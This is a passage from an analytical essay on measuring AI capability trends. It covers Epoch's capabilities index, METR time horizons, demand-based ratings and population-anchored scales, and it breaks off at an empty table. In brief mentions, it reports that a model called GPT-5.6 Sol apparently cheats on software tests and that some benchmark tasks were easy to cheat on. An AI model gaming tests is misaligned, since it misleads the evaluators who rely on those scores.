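The researchers compared their formula's predicted scores with the actual scores. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25. Over the whole dataset, a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. Because the formula had been fitted to these same scores, this shows that one number summarises them fairly well, but not that the formula would predict new scores equally well.

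METR's time horizons provide a more independent check, since the index doesn't include METR's tests. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had time horizons, and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both results, and a high figure is much easier to get with so few. The index therefore seems to capture something beyond the particular benchmarks in it, although any two measures that have risen steadily over the years would agree to some extent.

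The result also doesn't depend heavily on any small group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best systems gained 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

A check for gaming compared benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported with benchmarks that none of them had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences this large, so the gap could be due to chance. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

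Some systems don't fit a single scale well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, as did Gemini models on GeoBench, which relies on images. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for some fields, scaled to match the general one. For example, a system with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a system with a general index of 160. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests.

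There is nevertheless good evidence for a strong general factor. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was lower between benchmarks in the same field (0.68) than between benchmarks in different fields (0.79), whereas the opposite would be expected if mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into fields by hand, so poor classification could partly explain this result.

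The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its questions would count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues recognise this and would prefer to use results for individual questions, but those aren't available for many benchmarks.

### How the assumed curve fixes the intervals

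Lewis objects that the distances between systems on the index come from the assumed curve, or link function, much as the distances on an IQ scale come from the bell curve. Suppose three systems score 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark. The logistic curve makes the two gaps in ability almost equal, at 2.0 and 1.9 units. With a clipped straight line, where the score rises evenly with ability until it reaches 100%, the second gap is about a quarter of the first.

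Ho and colleagues fitted both curves to their data, with these results:

| | Logistic | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.8641 | 0.8683 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |
| BIC (lower is better) | −5,178 | −5,159 |

The first two measures slightly favour the line and the last two slightly favour the logistic curve. Both versions have 253 parameters, so all four measures should favour the same version if they came from the same calculation. Some probably come from cross-validation, in which the researchers predict scores that they left out of the fit.

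The near tie isn't surprising. A straight line that climbs from 0% to 100% over five units of ability is never more than 8 points from the logistic curve, and typical prediction errors of 10 points can easily hide a difference of that size.

Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem. It might change whether one small step between releases looks bigger than another, but the overall picture would be much the same. The extreme example above exaggerates the difference, because most of the information about a strong system comes from harder benchmarks rather than from its last few points on an easy one. The system scores nearer 50% on those harder benchmarks, where the two curves nearly agree.

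His more serious objection concerns the assumption that every benchmark follows the *same* curve, apart from its position and steepness. Let $f_b$ be the true curve for benchmark $b$, and let $g$ be any function that stretches and squeezes the ability scale without changing the order. Then

$$\text{score} = f_b(C_m) = f_b\big(g^{-1}(g(C_m))\big)$$

The stretched abilities $g(C_m)$ predict the same scores as the original ones if each benchmark's curve changes to compensate. If the curves can have any rising shape, the scores determine only the order of the systems. But if every curve has to be logistic, $g$ can only move the zero point and change the unit, so the scores also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between systems.

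There is little reason to expect all benchmarks to have curves of the same shape. For example, if half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty −3, half have difficulty 3, and all follow the Rasch model perfectly, a system with ability 0 scores 50%, one with ability 3 scores 75%, and one with ability 6 scores 98%. A logistic curve through the first two scores would predict 90% for the third, so the benchmark's curve isn't logistic even though each question's curve is.

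This freedom matters most where one group of benchmarks stops separating systems and another starts. Suppose someone doubles all distances above an ECI of 145 and leaves the rest of the scale unchanged. Benchmarks that only separate systems below 145 keep the same curves, and those that only separate systems above it still have logistic curves, but with half the discrimination. Only benchmarks that separate systems on both sides of 145 get a bend in their curves, so only they provide evidence against the stretched scale. A benchmark with a gentle slope, like WeirdML, is more useful for detecting the stretch than a steep one.

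This adds to Lewis's concern about benchmarks designed around current systems. If progress slowed while new benchmarks separated systems over narrower ranges of ability, only the index's assumption of a shared curve would distinguish this from steady progress. An error in that assumption could produce a bend like the faster rise that the ECI shows from 2024. A claim about acceleration therefore needs support from benchmarks that cover the whole period or from tests of the curves themselves, though the objection doesn't establish that the index's intervals are wrong.

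### What Epoch claims for its scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a single ECI value means nothing by itself. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, and that a change in a trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

Part of this claim follows from the formula, because a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever on the scale it occurs, about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Calling the rise "impressive" goes beyond the formula. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the formula holds, this ratio describes changes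 in log-odds on Epoch's benchmarks, but the fitting gives no reason to think it also describes how impressed people should be.

In an early result that included older systems, Ho and colleagues estimated abilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and they describe it as possibly twice as large. Many people had felt that GPT-5 was the smaller advance.

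Ho and colleagues suggest two explanations. Developers released many notable systems between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, so users may have got used to the improvement in stages. The estimates for early systems are also unreliable because few results exist. The GPT-5 estimate comes from the model's highest reasoning setting, so part of the step may also reflect the extra computation used on each question.

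Lewis offers a simpler explanation, that the intervals come from the assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. The published index starts in 2023, which leaves out the awkward comparison with GPT-3. In the discussion of the index's launch, Epoch replied that it could technically include older systems, but that estimates from so little data could mislead. Both explanations could be right. More results for GPT-3-era systems would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't show that a unit at the bottom of the scale represents the same difference in capability as a unit at the top.

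One reader of Lewis's essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another argued that a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same progress in different units. This is correct for the odds of success, because adding a constant to ability multiplies those odds by a constant, but it doesn't settle which unit better represents capability. A third reader recommended working as engineers do, by building a model that predicts the outcomes they need and continually checking whether it works. On this view, the ECI should be judged by its predictions, such as the one for time horizons, and it can be useful even if its intervals have no deeper meaning.

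### Rasch and Mokken scales

An evaluator could avoid differing discriminations by returning to the Rasch model, but would then have to use only benchmarks with nearly equal discriminations and discard the rest, even those that test important skills. A Rasch scale couldn't include both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example.

Mokken scaling takes the opposite approach and doesn't assume any particular curve. In its basic form, it requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. It can keep nearly all the benchmarks, but it only ranks the systems.

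| | Rasch | Two-parameter model (ECI) | Mokken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the curves | Same shape and same steepness | Same shape, different steepness | They never fall |
| WeirdML and ARC-AGI | One has to go | Both stay | Both stay |
| What it means for one system to lead another | The same ratio of odds on every item | A different ratio on each item | Higher ability, by an unknown amount |

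In the example with three systems, a Mokken scale would rank C above B and B above A, but it wouldn't show which step was larger. A Rasch scale would place C 2 units above B, because it assumes that Y has the same discrimination as X. Neither scale adds information about Y.

Even a successful Rasch scale would have the same weakness as Elo ratings for benchmarks. As Lewis argues, its intervals would measure the odds of answering questions correctly, not skill at mathematics or programming. The scale would still be useful for a narrow field in which the benchmark tasks closely resemble the real work. For general capability, the cleaner intervals probably wouldn't justify discarding every benchmark with the wrong slope.

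### Growth in school tests

In education, vertical scaling joins tests for different school years to measure pupils' growth. Lewis calls it the closest human equivalent of the ECI and says it is notoriously difficult. Depending on the method, pupils' growth can appear to shrink or to increase sharply as they get older, and there is little evidence about which method is right.

Lewis gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Tests for neighbouring years share some questions. On the questions shared by the Year 3 and Year 4 tests, Year 3 pupils get 50% right and Year 4 pupils get 65%. On those shared by the Year 4 and Year 5 tests, Year 4 pupils get 50% and Year 5 pupils get 62%.

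| Statistical model | Growth from Year 3 to Year 4 | Growth from Year 4 to Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Two-parameter, with a discrimination of 0.7 for the second set of shared questions | 0.62 | 0.70 |

When the same answers are scored with two different models, pupils' growth slows down by about a fifth under the Rasch model but speeds up by about an eighth under the two-parameter model.

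School testers have far more data for choosing between such models. A human test may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 AI models in the ECI, and most of the AI models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. The gap in data is a little smaller than these counts suggest, because each benchmark score averages many questions, whereas a pupil's answer to one question is either right or wrong.

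Errors also build up when a scale depends on a chain of tests. If each link between neighbouring tests has an independent error of 0.2 units, a comparison across four links has an error of about 0.4. Evaluators could shorten the chain by running more old systems on new benchmarks and more new systems on old ones.

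## Scales anchored in human performance

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Because this doesn't depend on AI results, researchers can place very different systems on one scale without a long chain of overlapping tests. Lee reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours.

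### From timed people to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score the results. The tasks come from RE-Bench, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomous Software Tasks) and a set of very short tasks called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions).

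According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

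METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula is essentially the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $\alpha$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is 50% when $t$ equals $h$. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%. In METR's 2025 results it was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. A system with that ratio and a 50% horizon of 5 hours would have these chances:

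| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

On this curve, the 99% horizon would be about 90 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could change them drastically.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so an agent with a horizon of 5 hours usually works for much less than 5 hours. Its success rate on 5-hour tasks is about 50% overall, but varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

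The formula assumes that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced this assumption with a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that AI systems found half-hour tasks hardly any harder than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a chart of horizons, steady improvement would look like a burst of progress in the flat range. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

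Fitting one curve to all tasks can also lower a system's estimated horizon when the system gets better at short tasks. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a system solves 90% of 10-minute tasks and 60% of 6-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 13.5 hours. If the system solved 99% of the 10-minute tasks and still 60% of the 6-hour tasks, the curve would be steeper and would reach 50% at about 8.5 hours.

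Lewis thinks the cause is that HCAST tasks separate systems more sharply than SWAA tasks do, so no single slope fits both. An HCAST task may consist of many small steps that all have to succeed, which would magnify small differences in reliability. Whatever the cause, a measure of ability shouldn't fall when a system solves more tasks. The effect is small compared with the other uncertainties in Opus 4.6's horizon, but comparisons between systems that fail different numbers of short tasks need care.

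### Time Horizon 1.1 and later revisions

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
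| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so progress looks faster. Horizons grow 4.6-fold a year under the original estimates and 6.9-fold under the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is difficulty drift, though it also considers the new set better than the old one.

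The 95% confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days). The overlap is limited evidence that the estimates agree, because the intervals include the uncertainty from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of theirs. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

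METR also switched harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the original tasks in the old harness, but METR found that the switch explained a relatively small part of the changes.

METR made another revision on 3 March, correcting a mistake in the regularisation of its curves, the penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. This penalty typically flattens a curve, which lengthens the horizon of a system that solves most of the tasks. The correction seems to have shortened the horizons of recent systems. In an interview that Lee quotes, METR's Joel Becker had put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, but by April METR's published figure was about 12 hours. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, down from 320 in January.

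The longest tasks are the scale's weakest part. For 26 of the 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, nobody measured the length by properly timing people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends even more on how METR treats cheating.

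Better measurements of how long tasks take people would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs.

METR has since also used other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. On 5 November it published a report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR measured how much the company's models had improved with Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

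METR updated the time horizon chart on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human time is a weaker anchor for work like this because two people can each spend a day designing an evaluation and produce results of very different quality.

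### Whose time sets the scale

Suppose that a system's horizon really rises from 30 minutes to 4 hours in a year, as measured by a standard group of programmers. That is three doublings, or one every four months. The record would look different if METR had timed other people:

| How the tasks get their lengths | First horizon | Second horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard programmers do every task | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 4 months |
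| People twice as fast do every task | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 4 months |
| People twice as fast do only the tasks over an hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 months |
| Experts guess the tasks over an hour at twice their true length | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 3 months |

If everyone is twice as fast, all the horizons halve and the doubling time is unchanged. The trend changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. The last two rows are realistic risks, because people who can finish a very long task may be unusually skilled, and METR estimates the lengths of most of its long tasks. (The rows simplify what happens near one hour, where the altered lengths would mix with the unaltered ones.)

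In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's description partly supports this, since most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But a biased sample by itself affects the length of the time horizons, not their growth rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because if one person finishes a task in six hours and three others give up after eight, METR's rule would record six hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is good evidence that ordinary timing errors don't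 create the exponential trend. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks (the third row of the table), and has asked METR for the data.

People who know a project well are much faster than the contractors METR times. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors at tasks that came up in maintaining METR's software. METR therefore compares its times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. A 5-hour task on its scale might take someone who knows the project half an hour.

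This difference could explain part of a large gap between METR's scale and records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures roughly imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of around 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting its data for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

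If insiders are ten times as fast, that would leave a gap of three- or fourfold. Real research is also less tidy than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy ones. But both of Naam's figures are uncertain. One is an extrapolation, and the other is an 80% horizon, which depends heavily on flawed requests. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a system that completed all the rest would only just reach 80%. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of a company's real work, but a weaker guide to the size of the difference.

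### Does exponential time mean exponential ability?

Horizons grow exponentially, and many people conclude that AI ability does too. Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how people's time depends on difficulty. He proposes that the time someone needs grows roughly as

$$\text{time} \sim 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

A person of ability 0 would take 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes to do tasks of difficulty 1, 2 and 3. A person of ability 1 would take a tenth as long on each. If an AI system can do tasks one unit harder each year, its horizon grows tenfold a year, even though its ability rises by the same amount each year.

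Lewis supports this with examples and data. He would need seconds for a times-table problem and weeks with textbooks for a mathematics doctoral exam question, but few people would say the second is tens of thousands of times as hard. Psychologists find that the times people take on a task are often spread symmetrically around the average on a logarithmic scale, and that differences in ability multiply those times. The times of METR's contractors follow a similar pattern. METR's results also look almost the same when the share of tasks solved replaces the logarithm of the horizon. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a system that gained 12 points a year would roughly quadruple its horizon each year.

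Taking horizons literally as amounts of ability has odd consequences. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain would count as a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison is partly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate is very uncertain. With 80% horizons, the same step is only 40% as large as everything before it. But his other examples don't depend on one noisy estimate. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

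These examples make it hard to defend minutes as units of ability, but they don't show that the logarithm of minutes is the right unit. The formula above uses the difference between ability and difficulty. If we define both as powers of ten instead, the formula uses their ratio, and the predicted times are exactly the same. We therefore can't determine from the observed times which version gives the true size of the steps, and Lewis accepts that the choice is partly a matter of taste.

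The best defence of ordinary hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour. At $50 an hour, an 8-hour task costs $400 and a 4-hour task $200, so the longer one is worth twice as much to someone who would otherwise pay a person to do it. On this view, the horizon measures economic usefulness and need not measure intelligence.

The value of a longer horizon also depends on how much work there is at each length. Suppose 60% of a firm's paid hours go to tasks of up to an hour, 30% to tasks of one to eight hours, and 10% to longer ones. Raising the horizon from one hour to eight brings another 30% of the firm's hours within reach. Raising it from 8 hours to 64 brings in at most another 10%. Both increases are eightfold, and the second adds many more hours to the horizon, but it is worth less to this firm. An agent that completes a task half the time may also save little work if someone has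 to check every result.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and people produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent produces more improvement for the money. METR tested the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% speed-up. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and it covers only one contest. Still, the expenditure horizon compares labour costs more directly than task length does, because it includes the cost of running the agent and its experiments.

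### Rating what each task demands

A task's length doesn't show why the task is hard. One two-hour task may require obscure knowledge, while another may require a long chain of reasoning. ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates such demands separately. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it.

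A language model uses published rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, from level 0 to level 5 and above. It sees the question and its scoring rule but not any AI system's answers. A question might demand a lot of quantitative and logical reasoning but little attention and scanning. Evaluators can then see how a system's success falls as each demand rises, much as METR does with task length. The results for all the scales form an ability profile.

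Here is a simplified, invented case with two scales:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which system X succeeds half the time | 4 | 2 |
| Level at which system Y succeeds half the time | 2 | 4 |
| Demands of new question A | 3 | 1 |
| Demands of new question B | 1 | 3 |

X should be more likely to solve A, and Y more likely to solve B. An evaluator can predict this before either system sees the questions, because the ratings come from the text alone. The profiles also explain why benchmarks can disagree. The two systems would score about the same on a test with equal numbers of questions like A and B, but X would score higher on a test made mostly of questions like A. A single general ability, as in the ECI, would not show this difference.

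Romero and colleagues see another advantage in using a written rubric, which can stay the same over time. Most item response models of AI instead estimate difficulty from the results of existing AI systems, which change quickly. Ratings based on a rubric may still change, though, if a new language model interprets it differently.

### Which humans "human level" refers to

Claims that AI has reached human level are often based on comparisons with whichever people were easiest to test. Romero and colleagues note that specialists average about 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and that leading models had reached 85% to 88%. A typical person would have scored far lower than the specialists, so a model could be well above the average human and still fall below the test's "human level" baseline. METR's task-length scale is based on skilled professionals who are new to the project. Romero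 and colleagues think task length is a more meaningful human scale than most, but they also note that these professionals are a very specific sample.

They propose using everyone in the world as the reference group. If $p$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person would answer a question correctly under exam conditions, the question's level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer lie between levels 0 and 1, those that 1% to 10% can answer lie between levels 1 and 2, and so on. "Human level" then becomes a position in a distribution, so there is no need to pick one group's performance as the human level. For example, if 2% of people worldwide and 70% of specialists can answer a certain kind of question, that kind of question is at level 1.7. A system that answers half of such questions is far above the typical person and below the typical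 specialist.

On the original ADeLe scales, roughly a tenth as many people should succeed at each level as at the one below, but this ratio may be wrong for some scales. If the true base for knowledge were 4 rather than 10, 1 person in 64 could answer a level-3 question, not 1 in 1,000. Two systems at level 3 on different scales could then rank very differently relative to people. Romero and colleagues therefore estimate a base for each scale. After this adjustment, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other capabilities.

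Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the UK Biobank health study. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who attempted it and their success rate, and have it estimate the world population's rate. The model has to allow for differences such as age, schooling, forgetting after school, illness and language.

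Earlier research found that language models are poor at estimating how hard questions are for people, but the task is easier here because the model starts from a real success rate. To check its estimates, the researchers had it predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. They report that the best versions of the method had low errors and mostly preserved the order of difficulty. This supports the method for people like those in the samples. It is much weaker evidence for adults who never went to school or who speak languages the tests didn't cover, and no comparable results exist for checking those estimates.

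A scale anchored in the whole population can also be spaced in more than one way. Romero and colleagues treat their levels as a ratio scale, so equal ratios of rarity are equal steps. An IQ scale would use the same data on rarity but space people differently. Suppose only the top 10% of people can solve one question, the top 1% a second and the top 0.1% a third. The questions are at levels 1, 2 and 3, but the corresponding IQs are about 119, 135 and 146, so the second step is about a quarter smaller than the first.

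The reference population also changes. If better schooling raised the share of people who can answer a question from 1% to 2%, the question's level would fall from 2 to 1.7. The rating of a system that could barely answer such questions would drop by the same amount, even though the system had not changed. Evaluators who want to compare systems across decades would therefore have to use the population of one particular year as the standard.

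## When a comparison over time has empirical content

A claim that AI systems have improved has empirical content if some obtainable result would count against it. Suppose someone says that this year's best system is better at school mathematics than last year's. If both systems attempt 400 new problems and last year's solves more, that counts against the claim. But no score could count against the claim that AI ability always grows at a constant rate if someone explains every slowdown in scores by saying that points near the ceiling must be worth more.

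The philosopher Karl Popper equated a statement's empirical content with the observations it rules out. The definition used here also requires that someone be able to make those observations. The claim that mercury thermometers agree with one another meets this standard, because it rules out different readings at 350 °C, and Regnault observed such a difference when he tested them.

### Six conditions

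A comparison between dates has to meet six conditions. If it fails any of them, the result that seems to support the claim could easily have appeared even if the claim were false.

The test must leave room for scores to rise or fall. RealToxicityPrompts is a widely used test of whether language models produce offensive text. According to Jiang and colleagues, several versions of GPT could no longer be distinguished by their scores on it by 2023, yet safety researchers kept using it after 2024. If a developer used such a test to show that a new model was no more toxic than the old one, the two would probably score about the same even if the new model were more toxic.

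The comparison also needs anchors, which are some questions or some systems that stay the same between the two dates. To illustrate how to analyse questions, Jiang and colleagues use results from 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU and 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a variant meant to be harder. The two groups have no models in common. If the average success rate were 60% in both, we could not tell from those averages alone whether the newer models were better and the newer questions harder, or whether neither had changed.

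An anchor can keep the same wording and still violate measurement invariance, the condition that equal ability gives equal chances of success at both dates. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American pupils know, used the same question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen reports that the question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. Someone who used this question to link two science tests would have wrongly attributed the effect of news coverage to better teaching. Questions can also become harder as their content becomes outdated.

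The grader and harness also have to stay the same, or the evaluator has to rerun the old systems with the new grader and harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that so many details can affect a result that any two evaluation scores are hard to compare. People broke this condition when they compared GPT-6 Astra's launch score on ARC-AGI-3 with its predecessor's, which came from a different harness. The change of harness would probably have raised the score even if Astra had been no better.

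A conclusion about a trend should also hold on other defensible scales, meaning scales that someone has a reason to use other than the result they give, such as per cent correct, log-odds or the logarithm of the time humans take. No claim about acceleration holds on every scale that preserves the order of the scores, so that requirement would be too strict. *A New Approach to Avoiding Problems of Scale in Interpreting Trends* (1988) discusses the same difficulty in American reading results, which NAEP reported on a scale that was not uniquely determined.

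Zwick (1992) points out in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* that the choice of statistic also matters. Suppose three developers' systems score 40%, 50% and 60% one year and 30%, 50% and 80% the next. The best score has risen by 20 points and the average by about 3, while the median has not changed. Whether "AI improved a lot" is true therefore depends on whether it refers to the best system or the typical one.

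Finally, someone has to specify the prediction in advance, including the test, the scale, the dates and the size of change that would count. Suppose progress has been steady on 12 benchmarks, and an analyst checks each for acceleration with a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. An analyst who reports only a benchmark with a false alarm will seem to have found a real change. ADeLe's ratings of what each question demands make it easier to make predictions in advance.

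In practice, nobody meets all six conditions perfectly, but an evaluator can often show that a violation is too small to matter. For example, a grading error worth 2 points would not erase a 30-point lead.

### Which claims need which conditions

*AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* argues that scores can help people rank models loosely and track whether a model can do a particular thing yet, but are very unreliable for claims that progress is slowing down or that models are more than halfway to superhuman coding. Claims about order need fewer of the six conditions, which helps explain this difference.

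| Condition | A beats B | A leads B by more than B leads C | Progress sped up | A has reached human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room on the scale | A and B not both at the same limit | For all three systems | Throughout both periods | For the system and the people |
| Unchanged anchors | If A and B took different tests | If the systems took different tests | Nearly always, since few tests last long enough | If people and system had different questions |
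| Measurement invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes, or drift at a steady rate | Yes, between people and systems |
| Stable grader and harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including people's time and tools |
| Other defensible scales | Only for averages of several tests | Yes | Yes | Only for averages of several tests |
| Prediction in advance | Which test | Which test and scale | Which tests, scale and dates | Which people and what score |

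Claims about acceleration are less demanding than the others in one respect, because constant drift doesn't affect them. If systems gain 0.5 log-odds a year and drift adds 0.2 every year, the measured gain is 0.7 every year. This overstates the rate of progress but correctly shows that it stayed constant. However, there is rarely a reason to assume that drift was constant while developers, graders and harnesses were all changing.

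A claim that a model performs at human level requires invariance between people and machines, though not an interval scale. Invariance is hard to achieve because some questions are much easier for one group than for the other. Romero and colleagues add that a human baseline loses much of its use once a harder benchmark replaces the original, since people would have to take the new test too. Romero and colleagues also cite a review of human baselines, which found that people and models had often answered different sets of questions.

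### When every question becomes easier

Invariance is hardest to check when drift affects every question equally. Under the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between a system's ability $C$ and the question's difficulty $D$. If every difficulty falls by 0.5, the gap becomes

$$C-(D-0.5) = (C+0.5)-D$$

The right-hand side is the gap for a system whose ability has grown by 0.5 on unchanged questions. The two explanations therefore predict the same results on every question:

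| Question | Chance of success in year 1 | Year 2, if every question is 0.5 easier | Year 2, if ability is 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
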